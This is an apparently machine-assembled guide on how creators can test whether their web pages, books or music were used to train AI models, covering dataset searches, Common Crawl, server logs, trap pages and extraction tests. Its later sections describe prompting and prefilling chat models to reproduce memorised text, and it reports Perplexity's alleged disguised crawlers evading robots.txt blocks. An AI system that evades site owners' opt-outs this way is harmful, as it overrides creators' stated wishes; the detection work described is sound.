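# How creators can detect whether their web content was used to train an AI model

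## What there is to prove, and what access to the model allows

Training data detection means finding out, from outside a company, whether its AI model learned from a particular text, image or recording. Generative models, which produce writing, pictures or music on request, learn from very large collections of existing material, much of it from the public web. Developers rarely publish a full list of this material, so a novelist, newspaper or photographer who wants to know whether a model learned from their work has to look for traces in datasets that other people have published, in the logs of their own website, or in the behaviour of the finished model.

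The question has come up in several lawsuits, including those brought by Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and by *The New York Times* against OpenAI. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, start from such cases and define a training data proof as evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular work. Creators can be sure of this themselves on much weaker evidence.

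### From a web page to a model

Suppose a boatbuilder's personal website has a 1,500-word essay about repairing a wooden hull. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, may fetch the essay, and the site's server log will record the visit. Many sites have a robots.txt file that lists what crawlers should not fetch, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. An AI developer may run the crawler itself. It may instead get the essay from a public archive of crawled pages, a company that sells data, or another site that reposted it, in which case the boatbuilder's log will show no trace of the developer.

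The crawler downloads a page's HTML, which contains menus, cookie notices and adverts as well as the essay. Extraction software keeps what it classifies as the main text and discards the rest. Filters then remove pages that are too short, in the wrong language or apparently spam, and deduplication removes repeated text. These steps remove much of what crawlers fetch, so a developer can store a page without ever training a model on it.

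If the essay survives, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the essay becomes about 2,000 tokens. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the text. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the essay gets a slightly higher probability.

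The loss measures how badly the model does at this exercise. For a text x of n tokens it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

L(x) = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20, the loss is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. If training raises that probability to 1 in 10, the loss falls to about 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls from 20 to 10. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well as someone choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens.

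A low loss on the essay suggests that the model was trained on it, but plain prose on a familiar subject also gets a low loss. Memorisation is narrower and means that the model retains particular items beyond the general patterns. If a model correctly completes the boatbuilder's sentence about how much the larch planks for one particular sloop cost, it has retained a detail that general knowledge of English or boats would not supply.

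Repetition in training strongly affects whether a text can be detected. Duan, Suri and colleagues note in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that developers normally pretrain for about one epoch, or one pass over the data, whereas earlier researchers who could tell used texts from unused ones had mostly studied models trained for more than ten. In the team's own experiments, more passes made used texts easier to identify, and deduplicating the data made them harder to identify. The models they tested had at most 12 billion parameters (weights), which is small by 2026 standards, and used texts were slightly easier to identify in the larger ones. Even so, an essay published on only one website is close to the hardest case to detect.

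After pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations (fine-tuning) and with rewards for preferred answers (reinforcement learning). The essay can also enter at this stage, for instance if someone turns it into questions and answers about hull repair. The facts may then survive while most of the wording disappears. Developers build image and music models in a similar way: they collect and filter works, attach captions or other labels, and train the model with a loss suited to pixels or sound.

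### Copying, training and reproduction

A creator may want to prove that someone copied their work, that a developer trained a model on it, or that the model can reproduce it. Each requires different evidence, but complaints about AI and creative work often conflate them.

Copying is usually the easiest to show. If the essay appears in a published dataset, whoever built the dataset had a copy, and a server log can show that a crawler downloaded the page. Neither proves training, because a filter may have dropped the essay afterwards or the developer may never have used that dataset.

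A developer that trained a model on a work must have had a copy, though perhaps not from the creator's site. The model may still be unable to recite the work. When a page appears only once among trillions of training tokens, usually no one can get the model to repeat any passage from it.

Reproduction is the most striking of the three, but it has innocent explanations that a creator needs to rule out. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that has just opened the boatbuilder's page can quote it without having been trained on it. A model may also have learned a passage from a forum post or review that quoted it. Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. Extraction gives the model the opening of a text and compares the model's continuation with the original. A text that fails the extraction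 test may still have been in the training data.

Even "trained on the work" is an imprecise description, because a developer could leave out the boatbuilder's essay and still train on many of its phrases. Duan and colleagues took documents that had been kept out of the training portion of the Pile, a public collection of training text, and measured what share of each document's seven-word sequences also appeared in that portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for computer code.

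None of these facts settles whether the use was authorised. "Unauthorised" can mean that the developer had no licence, that it took the work from behind a paywall or from a pirated copy, or that it ignored an opt-out such as a robots.txt rule. Creators do not always know what they have licensed. A freelance writer's publisher, for example, may have sold its archive to an AI company under a contract the writer has never read. Use without permission is also not always unlawful. United States law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use, and European Union law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has properly reserved the right. A positive result from the technical methods is evidence of copying, training or reproduction, but whether the law required permission must be argued separately.

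### Detection as a hypothesis test

Nearly every method for showing that a developer trained a model on a work is a statistical hypothesis test. The tester starts with the null hypothesis that the developer did not train the model on the work, then measures something about the model, such as its loss on the essay. If the result would be very unusual under the null hypothesis, the tester rejects the hypothesis and concludes that training took place.

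Two rates describe the accuracy of such a test. The false positive rate is how often it returns "trained on" for work the developer did not use, and the true positive rate is how often it does so for work the developer did use. A tester can always raise the true positive rate by accepting weaker evidence, but this also produces more false accusations, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

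A test with a 5% false positive rate, run on 1,000 works that no developer ever used, wrongly flags about 50 of them. A photographer who checks a whole archive this way will find "hits" even if no developer used the pictures. If a developer did use 100 of the 1,000 pictures, and the test has a true positive rate of 30%, it correctly flags about 30 pictures and wrongly flags about 45 of the other 900, so most of the flags are false. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same test would wrongly flag about one.

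The strength of a single result is expressed as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.01, a model that was not trained on the essay would produce such a result one time in a hundred. The chance that the developer is innocent also depends on how likely training was to begin with and on how many works the creator tried before finding this one, though people often misread a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance of innocence.

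Researchers who compare methods often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen used work a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For the simplest test, which treats a low loss as a sign of use, Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.513 on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They could compute it because the model's makers had published its training data. AUC also averages over thresholds with false positive rates that no judge would accept, so a method with a good AUC may still detect few used works when the false positive rate must stay below 1%.

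All of this depends on the null hypothesis that the developer did not train the model on the essay, which is vaguer than it looks. In a laboratory its meaning is clear, because researchers draw the training set at random from a larger pool and know what they left out. Zhang and colleagues ask what it should mean for a commercial model whose training set nobody outside the developer has seen. Does it cover models trained on any conceivable dataset without the essay, even one that contains a near-copy?

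Their answer is a thought experiment with two possible worlds. The developer has collected a dataset D that includes the work x, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to remove x before training the model f. Removing x leaves the dataset D₀, while keeping it gives D₁, which is the same as D. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained f on D₀, and the alternative is that it used D₁. The coin toss represents ordinary accidents of data collection, such as a crawler error that loses the page or a copyright filter that removes it.

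With the two worlds fixed, the error rates have exact definitions. Write T(f, x) for the quantity that the tester measures and S for the range of values that the tester will treat as proof. Then:

- False positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], where the developer trains f on D₀
- True positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], where the developer trains f on D₁

The probability is taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data, and over any randomness in the measurement. Measuring the false positive rate directly would require training the model many times without the essay and counting how often the test still came out positive.

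The definition is demanding because D₀ and D₁ differ only in x. If a forum user pasted three paragraphs of the essay into a discussion, those paragraphs are in both D₀ and D₁, and a low loss that comes from the forum post is a false positive. Zhang and colleagues allow x to be one text, one image or a whole collection, so a creator who cares about the essay wherever it appeared could define x as every copy of it. The claim under test then changes from "the developer trained on my page" to "the developer trained on my words, from some source".

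The main obstacle is that outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with the essay left out, so they cannot measure the false positive rate for a work that carries no mark.

### What the tester can see

What a tester can measure depends on their access to the model. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the output. With grey-box access, the tester also has the model's tokeniser, can feed in a chosen text, and can read the probability of each token, which is enough to compute loss and perplexity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) has grey-box access and more. For closed models, access depends on what the developer's API (the interface other software uses to query the model) returns.

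The level of access determines which tests are possible. Computing the model's loss on the essay requires grey-box access and, for a text this short, a single pass through the model. With output alone, a tester can look for reproduced passages or for statistical patterns across many answers. Huang and colleagues collected 20,000 generated texts from each model for their black-box test.

API documentation usually calls token probabilities "log probabilities" or "logprobs". By late 2026, most of the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models with clear documentation on the point did not return them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support them. For the wider GPT-6 family, the migration instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tell programmers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol lacks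 that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which suggests that they may still return log probabilities with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's November entry announcing GPT-6.2 does not mention log probabilities.

Anthropic's Claude models offer nothing comparable. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the guide to running software written for OpenAI's interface on Claude, lists requests for log probabilities as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". Huang and colleagues also give Claude as their example of a closed model that exposes neither its tokeniser nor its next-token predictions.

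Google offered token log probabilities (logprobs) and then withdrew them, as far as the record shows. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not. An undated reply from someone of unclear affiliation said this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, though it fits what the user observed. Google's migration guide for the Gemini 4 models does not mention log probabilities.

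Even a model that returns log probabilities may not give a tester what the research literature calls grey-box access. The feature that Dong describes covers only the tokens in the model's own output and their top alternatives, but the boatbuilder needs the probability of each token in the essay. The boatbuilder could try supplying the first hundred tokens, asking for one more, checking whether the real next token is among the alternatives, and repeating this some 1,900 times. But a chat model tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. A tester can sometimes get round that by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, but Google tells programmers to remove prefilled answers when they move to Gemini 4.

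Black-box testing has become harder too. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model picks the most probable token nearly every time, which is useful when looking for memorised text. OpenAI notes in the same September entry that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's compatibility guide lists any value below 1 as an error from Claude 4.7 onwards, and Google tells programmers to delete the setting for Gemini 4. A tester who wants the most probable continuation from one of these models has to ask many times and count the answers.

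### Work already public, and work still to come

A creator's options depend on whether the work is already published. The boatbuilder can search published datasets and server logs for the existing essay, look for its sentences in the model's output, and run statistical tests that work on unmarked text. If the model can be made to produce a long, distinctive passage from the essay, that may convince a judge without any retraining, because a model that wasn't trained on the passage would almost never produce it by chance. Zhang and colleagues count this as one of three sound ways to prove that a model was trained on particular data.

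Their other two options work only for material they haven't yet published. Before posting the next essay, the boatbuilder can insert a trap, which is a distinctive string drawn at random from a large set, or use software to add a watermark, which is a secret pattern in the wording. Both methods use a random choice, called the key, which the boatbuilder records. If a model wasn't trained on the essay, that choice can't have influenced it, so it should assign the chosen string no higher probability than the strings that weren't drawn. The boatbuilder can therefore calculate the false positive rate from the odds of the draw, without knowing what else the developer trained on.

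## Searching known datasets, crawl archives and server logs

The boatbuilder can search published datasets, web archives and the site's own server log without prompting a model. A hit in any of these usually means that somebody copied or at least catalogued the work, but finding out who did so and what they did next is harder.

### Search tools for published datasets

The easiest place to start is AI Watchdog, which the journalist Alex Reisner founded at *The Atlantic*. Reisner finds datasets that AI developers share and lets anyone search them by name or title. The project has search tools for film and television dialogue (published in November 2024), pirated books (March 2025), YouTube videos (September 2025) and music (June 2026). A musician can type in an artist name and get a list of songs without a subscription, as CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* describes.

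The music search covers four datasets with more than 21 million recordings between them. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*, people have downloaded each dataset several thousand times, but for most of them nobody outside the industry knows which companies have done so. The exception is the Free Music Archive, a set of roughly 100,000 tracks. Google and Stability AI have both taken material from it. The largest dataset, LAION-DISCO-12M, comes from LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open datasets. It contains only links to 12 million YouTube tracks and some data about them, so a developer would still have to download a song to train on it.

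A listing does not prove that a model was trained on the work. *The Atlantic* warns beside the search box that companies may leave works out when they train, and that some datasets hold several copies of the same work. Mixmag's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* reports that the singer SZA found 238 of her tracks through the tool and told followers that AI models had been trained on them. Some of those tracks may not have been used in training, and the 238 entries may include duplicates.

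Some datasets have a better documented link to a developer. In *My Writings Are in the LibGen AI Training Corpus*, Schneier (2025) reports getting 199 results for his name in LibGen, a huge library of pirated books and papers. According to court documents described in The Decoder's *The Atlantic's new tool lets you check if your work was used*, Meta trained its Llama models on LibGen. OpenAI said in 2025 that its current models did not include it, so the results are much stronger evidence against Meta than against OpenAI. They are inexact even for Meta. Schneier points out that the searchable copy dates from January 2025, after Meta is known to have accessed the library, and that Meta may have excluded some titles.

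Finding no match in these tools is only weak evidence that the content wasn't used, because they cover only the datasets that someone has found. beSpacific's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* quotes *The Atlantic* describing the recordings used to train any music model as "a closely guarded secret".

For pictures, the best-known tool is Have I Been Trained, which the company Spawning launched in 2022 to search LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion image links with captions that was the source of training data for the early Stable Diffusion models. An illustrator could search by name or upload a picture. Such software turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures, and returns the closest matches. It can find cropped and resized copies, but it also returns other people's pictures of the same subject. The illustrator has to compare the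 results by eye and note the web address of each match.

A dataset may list a creator's work under a web address the creator has never seen. Scientific American described an artist who found a hospital photograph of herself in LAION's data, although she had signed a form refusing permission to share it. Nobody could explain how it got there. A search today may also cover a different version of a dataset from the one a developer used. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version the next year.

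Book authors can also check whether their work was covered by Anthropic's settlement of a class action over pirated books. The settlement's administrator put a searchable list of the roughly 480,000 covered works online. A listing means that Anthropic downloaded the book from LibGen or a similar pirate library, but it does not show that Anthropic trained a model on it. Press reports often miss this distinction. Mielnik (2026), for example, writes in *Pomagasz AI i nawet o tym nie wiesz?* that Anthropic paid for training Claude on more than 440,000 books, but the claims it settled concerned downloading and keeping pirated copies. A book's absence from the list means little, particularly for authors outside the United States, because a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered in time with the US Copyright Office.

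### Looking up a page in Common Crawl

Most bloggers will find nothing in tools built for books and songs. Their work is more likely to reach an AI developer through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published free copies of web pages since 2007. Its archive now holds over 300 billion pages, and many public text datasets begin as a selection from it.

Common Crawl publishes an index for each crawl, which anyone can search by web address. Adding an asterisk after a site's address lists every captured page on the site. For each capture, the index gives the date, the website's status code, and the location of the copy in the archive's files. A creator can use that location to download the single record and read what the crawler received, which is worth doing because the capture may be an error message or a cookie notice.

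Each crawl samples only part of the web. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, collected between 6 and 19 November, including 767.9 million pages at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. The boatbuilder should therefore search every crawl since the essay went up. If a page had a 10% chance of inclusion in each crawl, and the crawls were independent, it would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of appearing in at least one of 20. Real crawls are not independent, and an obscure page can be absent from all of them.

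A capture shows that Common Crawl copied the page and that any developer could have downloaded that copy. The capture's date can also rule out some datasets. For example, Google built C4, a widely used text dataset, from a single crawl in April 2019, so an essay posted in 2023 cannot be in it.

A page may be missing from Common Crawl, among other reasons, because the crawler never found it or because something blocked the crawler. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company that serves pages on the site's behalf, and Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, warns that such a network may block Common Crawl's bot without telling the owner. Common Crawl's Host Index, introduced in April 2025, helps to distinguish the two cases. It has one row per host per crawl and includes status codes, so repeated refusals suggest a block.

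The search result can also be wrong. Reisner found that a search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained *New York Times* articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that more than 1,000 other domains gave similarly false results for several crawls. Common Crawl says it cannot edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, which it says are "not for legal confirmation of every URL's removal status". A publisher that has asked for removal therefore can't rely on a "no captures" result and would have to download the archive files to check.

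American publishers now want Common Crawl to delete its whole archive of their work (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). If they succeed, developers will keep what they have already downloaded, but creators will lose a way to check what the archive contained.

### Searching for the words themselves

The Common Crawl index is searched by web address, so it will miss a copy of the essay that someone pasted into a forum. The boatbuilder needs to search the text to find such copies. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in 2024, finds exact phrases of any length in several open datasets, including C4, the Pile and the training data for Ai2's OLMo models.

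The software can do this quickly because it sorts every position in the dataset by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other in the sorted list. To find the start of that block, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. This takes about log₂ N steps for N tokens, or about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. A second search finds the end of the block, and the distance between the two gives the number of matches.

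The search phrase should be long and distinctive, because ordinary seven-word sequences often appear in datasets that do not include the document they came from. In an essay about boatbuilding, the sentence giving the price of the larch planks is a better choice than a general remark about varnish. The phrase must also match exactly, so a search can fail because extraction turned a curly apostrophe into a straight one. Trying four or five phrases from different parts of the essay reduces the risk of missing a text that is in the dataset.

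How much a match proves depends on the dataset. Many developers have used C4 and the Pile, but each may have filtered them further. Ai2, by contrast, publishes both its OLMo models and the data they were trained on, so a match in that data is direct evidence that a particular model learned from those words. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool takes an answer that an OLMo model has just written, looks for long word-for-word matches in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match there does not mean the model took the sentence from that document, since the same phrase may occur in hundreds of others. Creators checking a particular work will usually do better to search for its phrases directly.

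Nobody outside a company can run such a search on data that the company keeps private, and this applies to the leading closed models.

### Reading server logs

A server log does not depend on anyone else publishing anything. Each line records one request, and a simplified one might look like this:

`203.0.113.7 [14/Oct/2026:03:12:44] "GET /hull-repair" 200 48210 "CCBot/2.0"`

The visitor's IP address (its numerical address on the internet) comes first, followed by the time and the page requested. The code 200 means the server sent the page, while 403 would mean it refused. The next figure is the number of bytes sent. The line ends with the user-agent string, in which the visiting software identifies itself. CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler.

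Some AI companies give different names to bots that do different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect material for training, while ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User fetch pages to answer users' questions. Frequent ChatGPT-User visits in a log therefore suggest that people are asking ChatGPT about the site's subject, and are poor evidence of training. Google lets sites refuse AI training under the name Google-Extended, but no crawler visits under that name. Google's ordinary search crawler fetches pages whether or not a site has refused, so the log doesn't show how Google will use them.

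User-agent strings are easy to fake because the visitor writes them. An unknown scraper can identify itself as GPTBot to gain access, or a crawler can present itself as an ordinary browser. An IP address is harder to fake because the server sends the page back to it. Several operators publish the IP ranges their crawlers use, so a creator can check whether a visitor identifying itself as GPTBot came from one of OpenAI's addresses. This check exposes impostors but doesn't identify crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent goes further by signing its requests cryptographically under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth.

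Server logs are also incomplete. Web hosts often delete them after a few weeks or months, and a content delivery network may send a crawler its stored copy of a page without contacting the boatbuilder's server. Logs also don't record any copy that a developer takes from an archive. According to Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Reddit have restricted the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, largely because they fear that AI companies collect their work from it.

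### Test pages that only a crawler should find

A creator who suspects a disguised crawler can publish a page that almost nobody else could know about and check whether its contents appear in an AI system's answers. Two companies have published accounts of testing Perplexity this way. Its "answer engine" searches the web and writes replies with citations.

The first is Cloudflare, a large content delivery network. Its customers had complained that Perplexity could still read pages from which they had blocked its crawlers. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues described in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* how they tested this on several newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. They used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away and also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about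 the domains, it described their contents in detail.

The logs suggested that Perplexity was reaching blocked pages with a disguised crawler. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software posing as Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside the company's published range. Cloudflare put this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, against 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Corral and colleagues found that ChatGPT's crawler, by comparison, read the robots.txt file and stopped, with no disguised visits afterwards. They also found that when Cloudflare blocked the disguised traffic, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, as one would expect if that traffic had been supplying the details.

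Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has an interest in the result. Perplexity disputed the traffic figures at the time, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsers for Perplexity's. That might change the number of requests attributed to Perplexity, but it would not explain how its answers included content from pages that its declared crawlers could not open.

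In its *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, Reddit says that it created a "test post" that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or one of the other companies must have taken it from Google's results pages. Such a test can detect scraping through Google, which Reddit's own logs could never reveal. Figures that Reddit subpoenaed from Google suggest that the three scraping companies collected about three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

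However, Reddit describes the test in only one paragraph, which gives neither the post's wording nor the questions Reddit asked and mentions no comparison with another AI system. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that Reddit never alleges that Perplexity accessed Google. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge let most of the claims about evading Google's defences go ahead in July 2026. At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations are plausible, and nobody has yet tested the evidence in court.

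Neither test is evidence of training. A developer cannot pretrain and release a new model within hours of a post appearing, so the text must have reached the answer through a live search or a database of recently collected pages. Reddit describes Perplexity's product as a store of collected pages combined with another company's language model. Reddit also says Perplexity claimed in 2024 that it was not training any models on Reddit content, and the test post does not contradict that claim.

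The boatbuilder can run a small version of the test. An unlinked page at a long random address on the existing site is better hidden than a new domain, whose security certificate would appear in public lists. The page should include an invented fact, such as an eight-digit serial number for a boat that does not exist, which a model would have one chance in 100 million of guessing. It is better for the server to generate a new number for each visitor and log it, so that if an AI system later repeats one, the boatbuilder can look up which request received it. A match would not show that a model was trained on the number. Testing for that requires a trap designed to remain detectable after training.

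### Checking a single URL

Suppose the boatbuilder posted the hull essay in March 2023, moved the site to a new domain in 2024, and starts looking in early December 2026. The boatbuilder first lists every address the essay has had, then searches the Common Crawl indexes for both addresses and finds two captures. The capture from June 2023 has status 200, and its record contains the whole essay. The capture from February 2025 has status 301, meaning the old address redirected the crawler to the new one, so its record contains none of the essay's text.

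The next step is to search the OLMo training data for phrases from the essay. The sentence about the larch planks has one match, in a forum thread where someone had quoted three paragraphs. Phrases from the rest of the essay have no matches, so Ai2 trained a model on those three paragraphs but probably not on the page itself.

The web host keeps logs for 90 days, so any records of visits in 2023 are gone. The recent entries include four from GPTBot and eleven from ChatGPT-User. One of the GPTBot visits came from an address outside OpenAI's published range, so the boatbuilder sets it aside. The other three are good evidence that OpenAI's training crawler downloaded the essay this autumn. But the earliest was on 8 September, five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so these visits cannot have supplied data for that release. If OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra on the essay, it got the text earlier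 or from another source, perhaps the June 2023 capture, but the boatbuilder cannot confirm or rule this out from any records they can search. The three log entries may still matter for a later model, so the boatbuilder should save them before the host deletes them.

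## Looking for reproduced text in a model's output

The boatbuilder found no record showing whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the hull essay. The boatbuilder can next try to extract the essay's text from the model itself. If the model continues a passage with two or three distinctive sentences from the original, word for word, it almost certainly learned them from a copy of the essay. Most attempts fail, though, even on text that a developer did use.

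### Why a long match is strong evidence

Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as a hypothesis test. The tester has a target text and a set of prompts, P, and rejects the null hypothesis if any of the prompts makes the model write the target. Let U be the set of plausible outputs, meaning every text of that length that could reasonably follow those prompts. If a model that wasn't trained on the target is about equally likely to produce any text in U, then roughly:

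False positive rate ≤ (number of prompts in P) / (number of texts in U)

This explains the rules of thumb that researchers already followed. The target should be long, around 50 tokens, and hard to predict, because both make U larger. The prompt should be short and not contain the target. For example, "5 6 7 8" is almost the only plausible continuation of "1 2 3 4", so producing it doesn't show that the model was trained on that text. The first half-sentence of a news report could continue in many ways, so reproducing the original continuation is stronger evidence.

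Nobody can count U exactly, but a simple calculation gives a rough size. Suppose that at every point in a 50-token passage, only two tokens are plausible and both are equally likely. The passage then has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁵. If the boatbuilder tries 1,000 prompts, the chance that any of them produces the right version by luck is about one in a trillion. A 10-token passage has only 1,024 versions, so 1,000 prompts would produce about one match by luck.

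The weak point is the assumption that the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the words before it. Software licences and legal notices can be so predictable that each token has a probability of 0.9. A 50-token passage would then have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a model would write it by luck about once in 200 attempts.

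Ordinary prose is much less predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and four books published after the model's training data ended. Excluding quotations from older works, the most predictable 50-token passage in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or an average of 0.29 to 0.38 per token. Longer prompts make a passage easier to predict. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model prompts of 200 to 800 tokens from a 2025 novel, and one passage out of about 62,000 reached roughly 10⁻¹⁶. That is close to the figure from the two-token assumption, which therefore slightly favours the developer. Newer models may predict prose better, but to write an unfamiliar 50-token passage once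 in 1,000 attempts, a model would need an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

### Running the test

The boatbuilder's 1,500-word essay divides into about 20 passages of 100 tokens. The first half of each can be the prompt and the second half the target. The best targets contain details that nobody could work out, such as the price of the larch planks. Quotations, standard safety warnings and copyright notices make poor targets because they appear on many other sites. The boatbuilder should choose the passages before seeing any output.

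For a chatbot, the prompt needs an instruction to continue the text word for word. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, with web search, saved memories and uploaded files switched off, so that the model can't access a copy of the essay. The prompt itself can also supply the answer. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of quoting the first line of *Harry Potter* and asking a chatbot to repeat it, which it will do whether or not it has memorised the book. Less obviously, a detailed summary in the prompt supplies the names, the events and their order.

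One attempt per passage is rarely enough. If the model has a probability p of reproducing the passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts if p is 1%, and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%.

The usual measure of overlap is the longest run of consecutive matching words. Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum for claiming extraction. Exact matching can be too strict, because one changed word splits a 60-word match into two short ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore allows up to five token edits. This revealed memorised passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 that exact matching had missed.

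Adding up many short matches is much less reliable than finding one long match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books when prompted with plot summaries. Cooper objects that this figure counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by accident, and the summaries may have supplied many of the rarer words. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper accepts the longest passages, some of them more than 460 words, as genuine extraction.

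The same prompts also need a control: comparable passages that cannot have been in the training data. The boatbuilder could use an unpublished essay about another boat, or one written after the model's release. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a p-value. If the tester runs N control passages, and m of them score at least as high as the passage under test, then:

p = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

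If none of 99 controls scores as high, p is 0.01. This p-value is valid only if the controls resemble the essay and the passage was chosen in advance. If the boatbuilder tests 20 passages and reports the best, the chance that at least one scores this well by luck could be as high as 20%.

Cooper and colleagues ran such a comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles written after it was collected. With 10-token targets, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The error rate estimated from the controls was 1.84%, so about a quarter of those matches could have occurred because the text was predictable. With 50-token targets, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Only one control passage matched at that length, and it contained text that was in the training data.

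### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues shows how much the results vary. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, which let them compute the probability of each passage without waiting for a model to generate it. They started a new passage every 10 characters, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, then calculated the share of each book that was inside at least one extracted passage.

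For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* novel and 49% for *The Alchemist*. It was under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta. All three books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had used for training. Across random passages from Books3, the model had memorised only about 0.6%, but an average that low can hide a book the model has memorised almost completely.

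The share also varies between models for the same book. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the share of *Harry Potter* was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for the much smaller Pythia 12B, although the training data of all three included Books3. For *The Alchemist*, the share was only 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are both about as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

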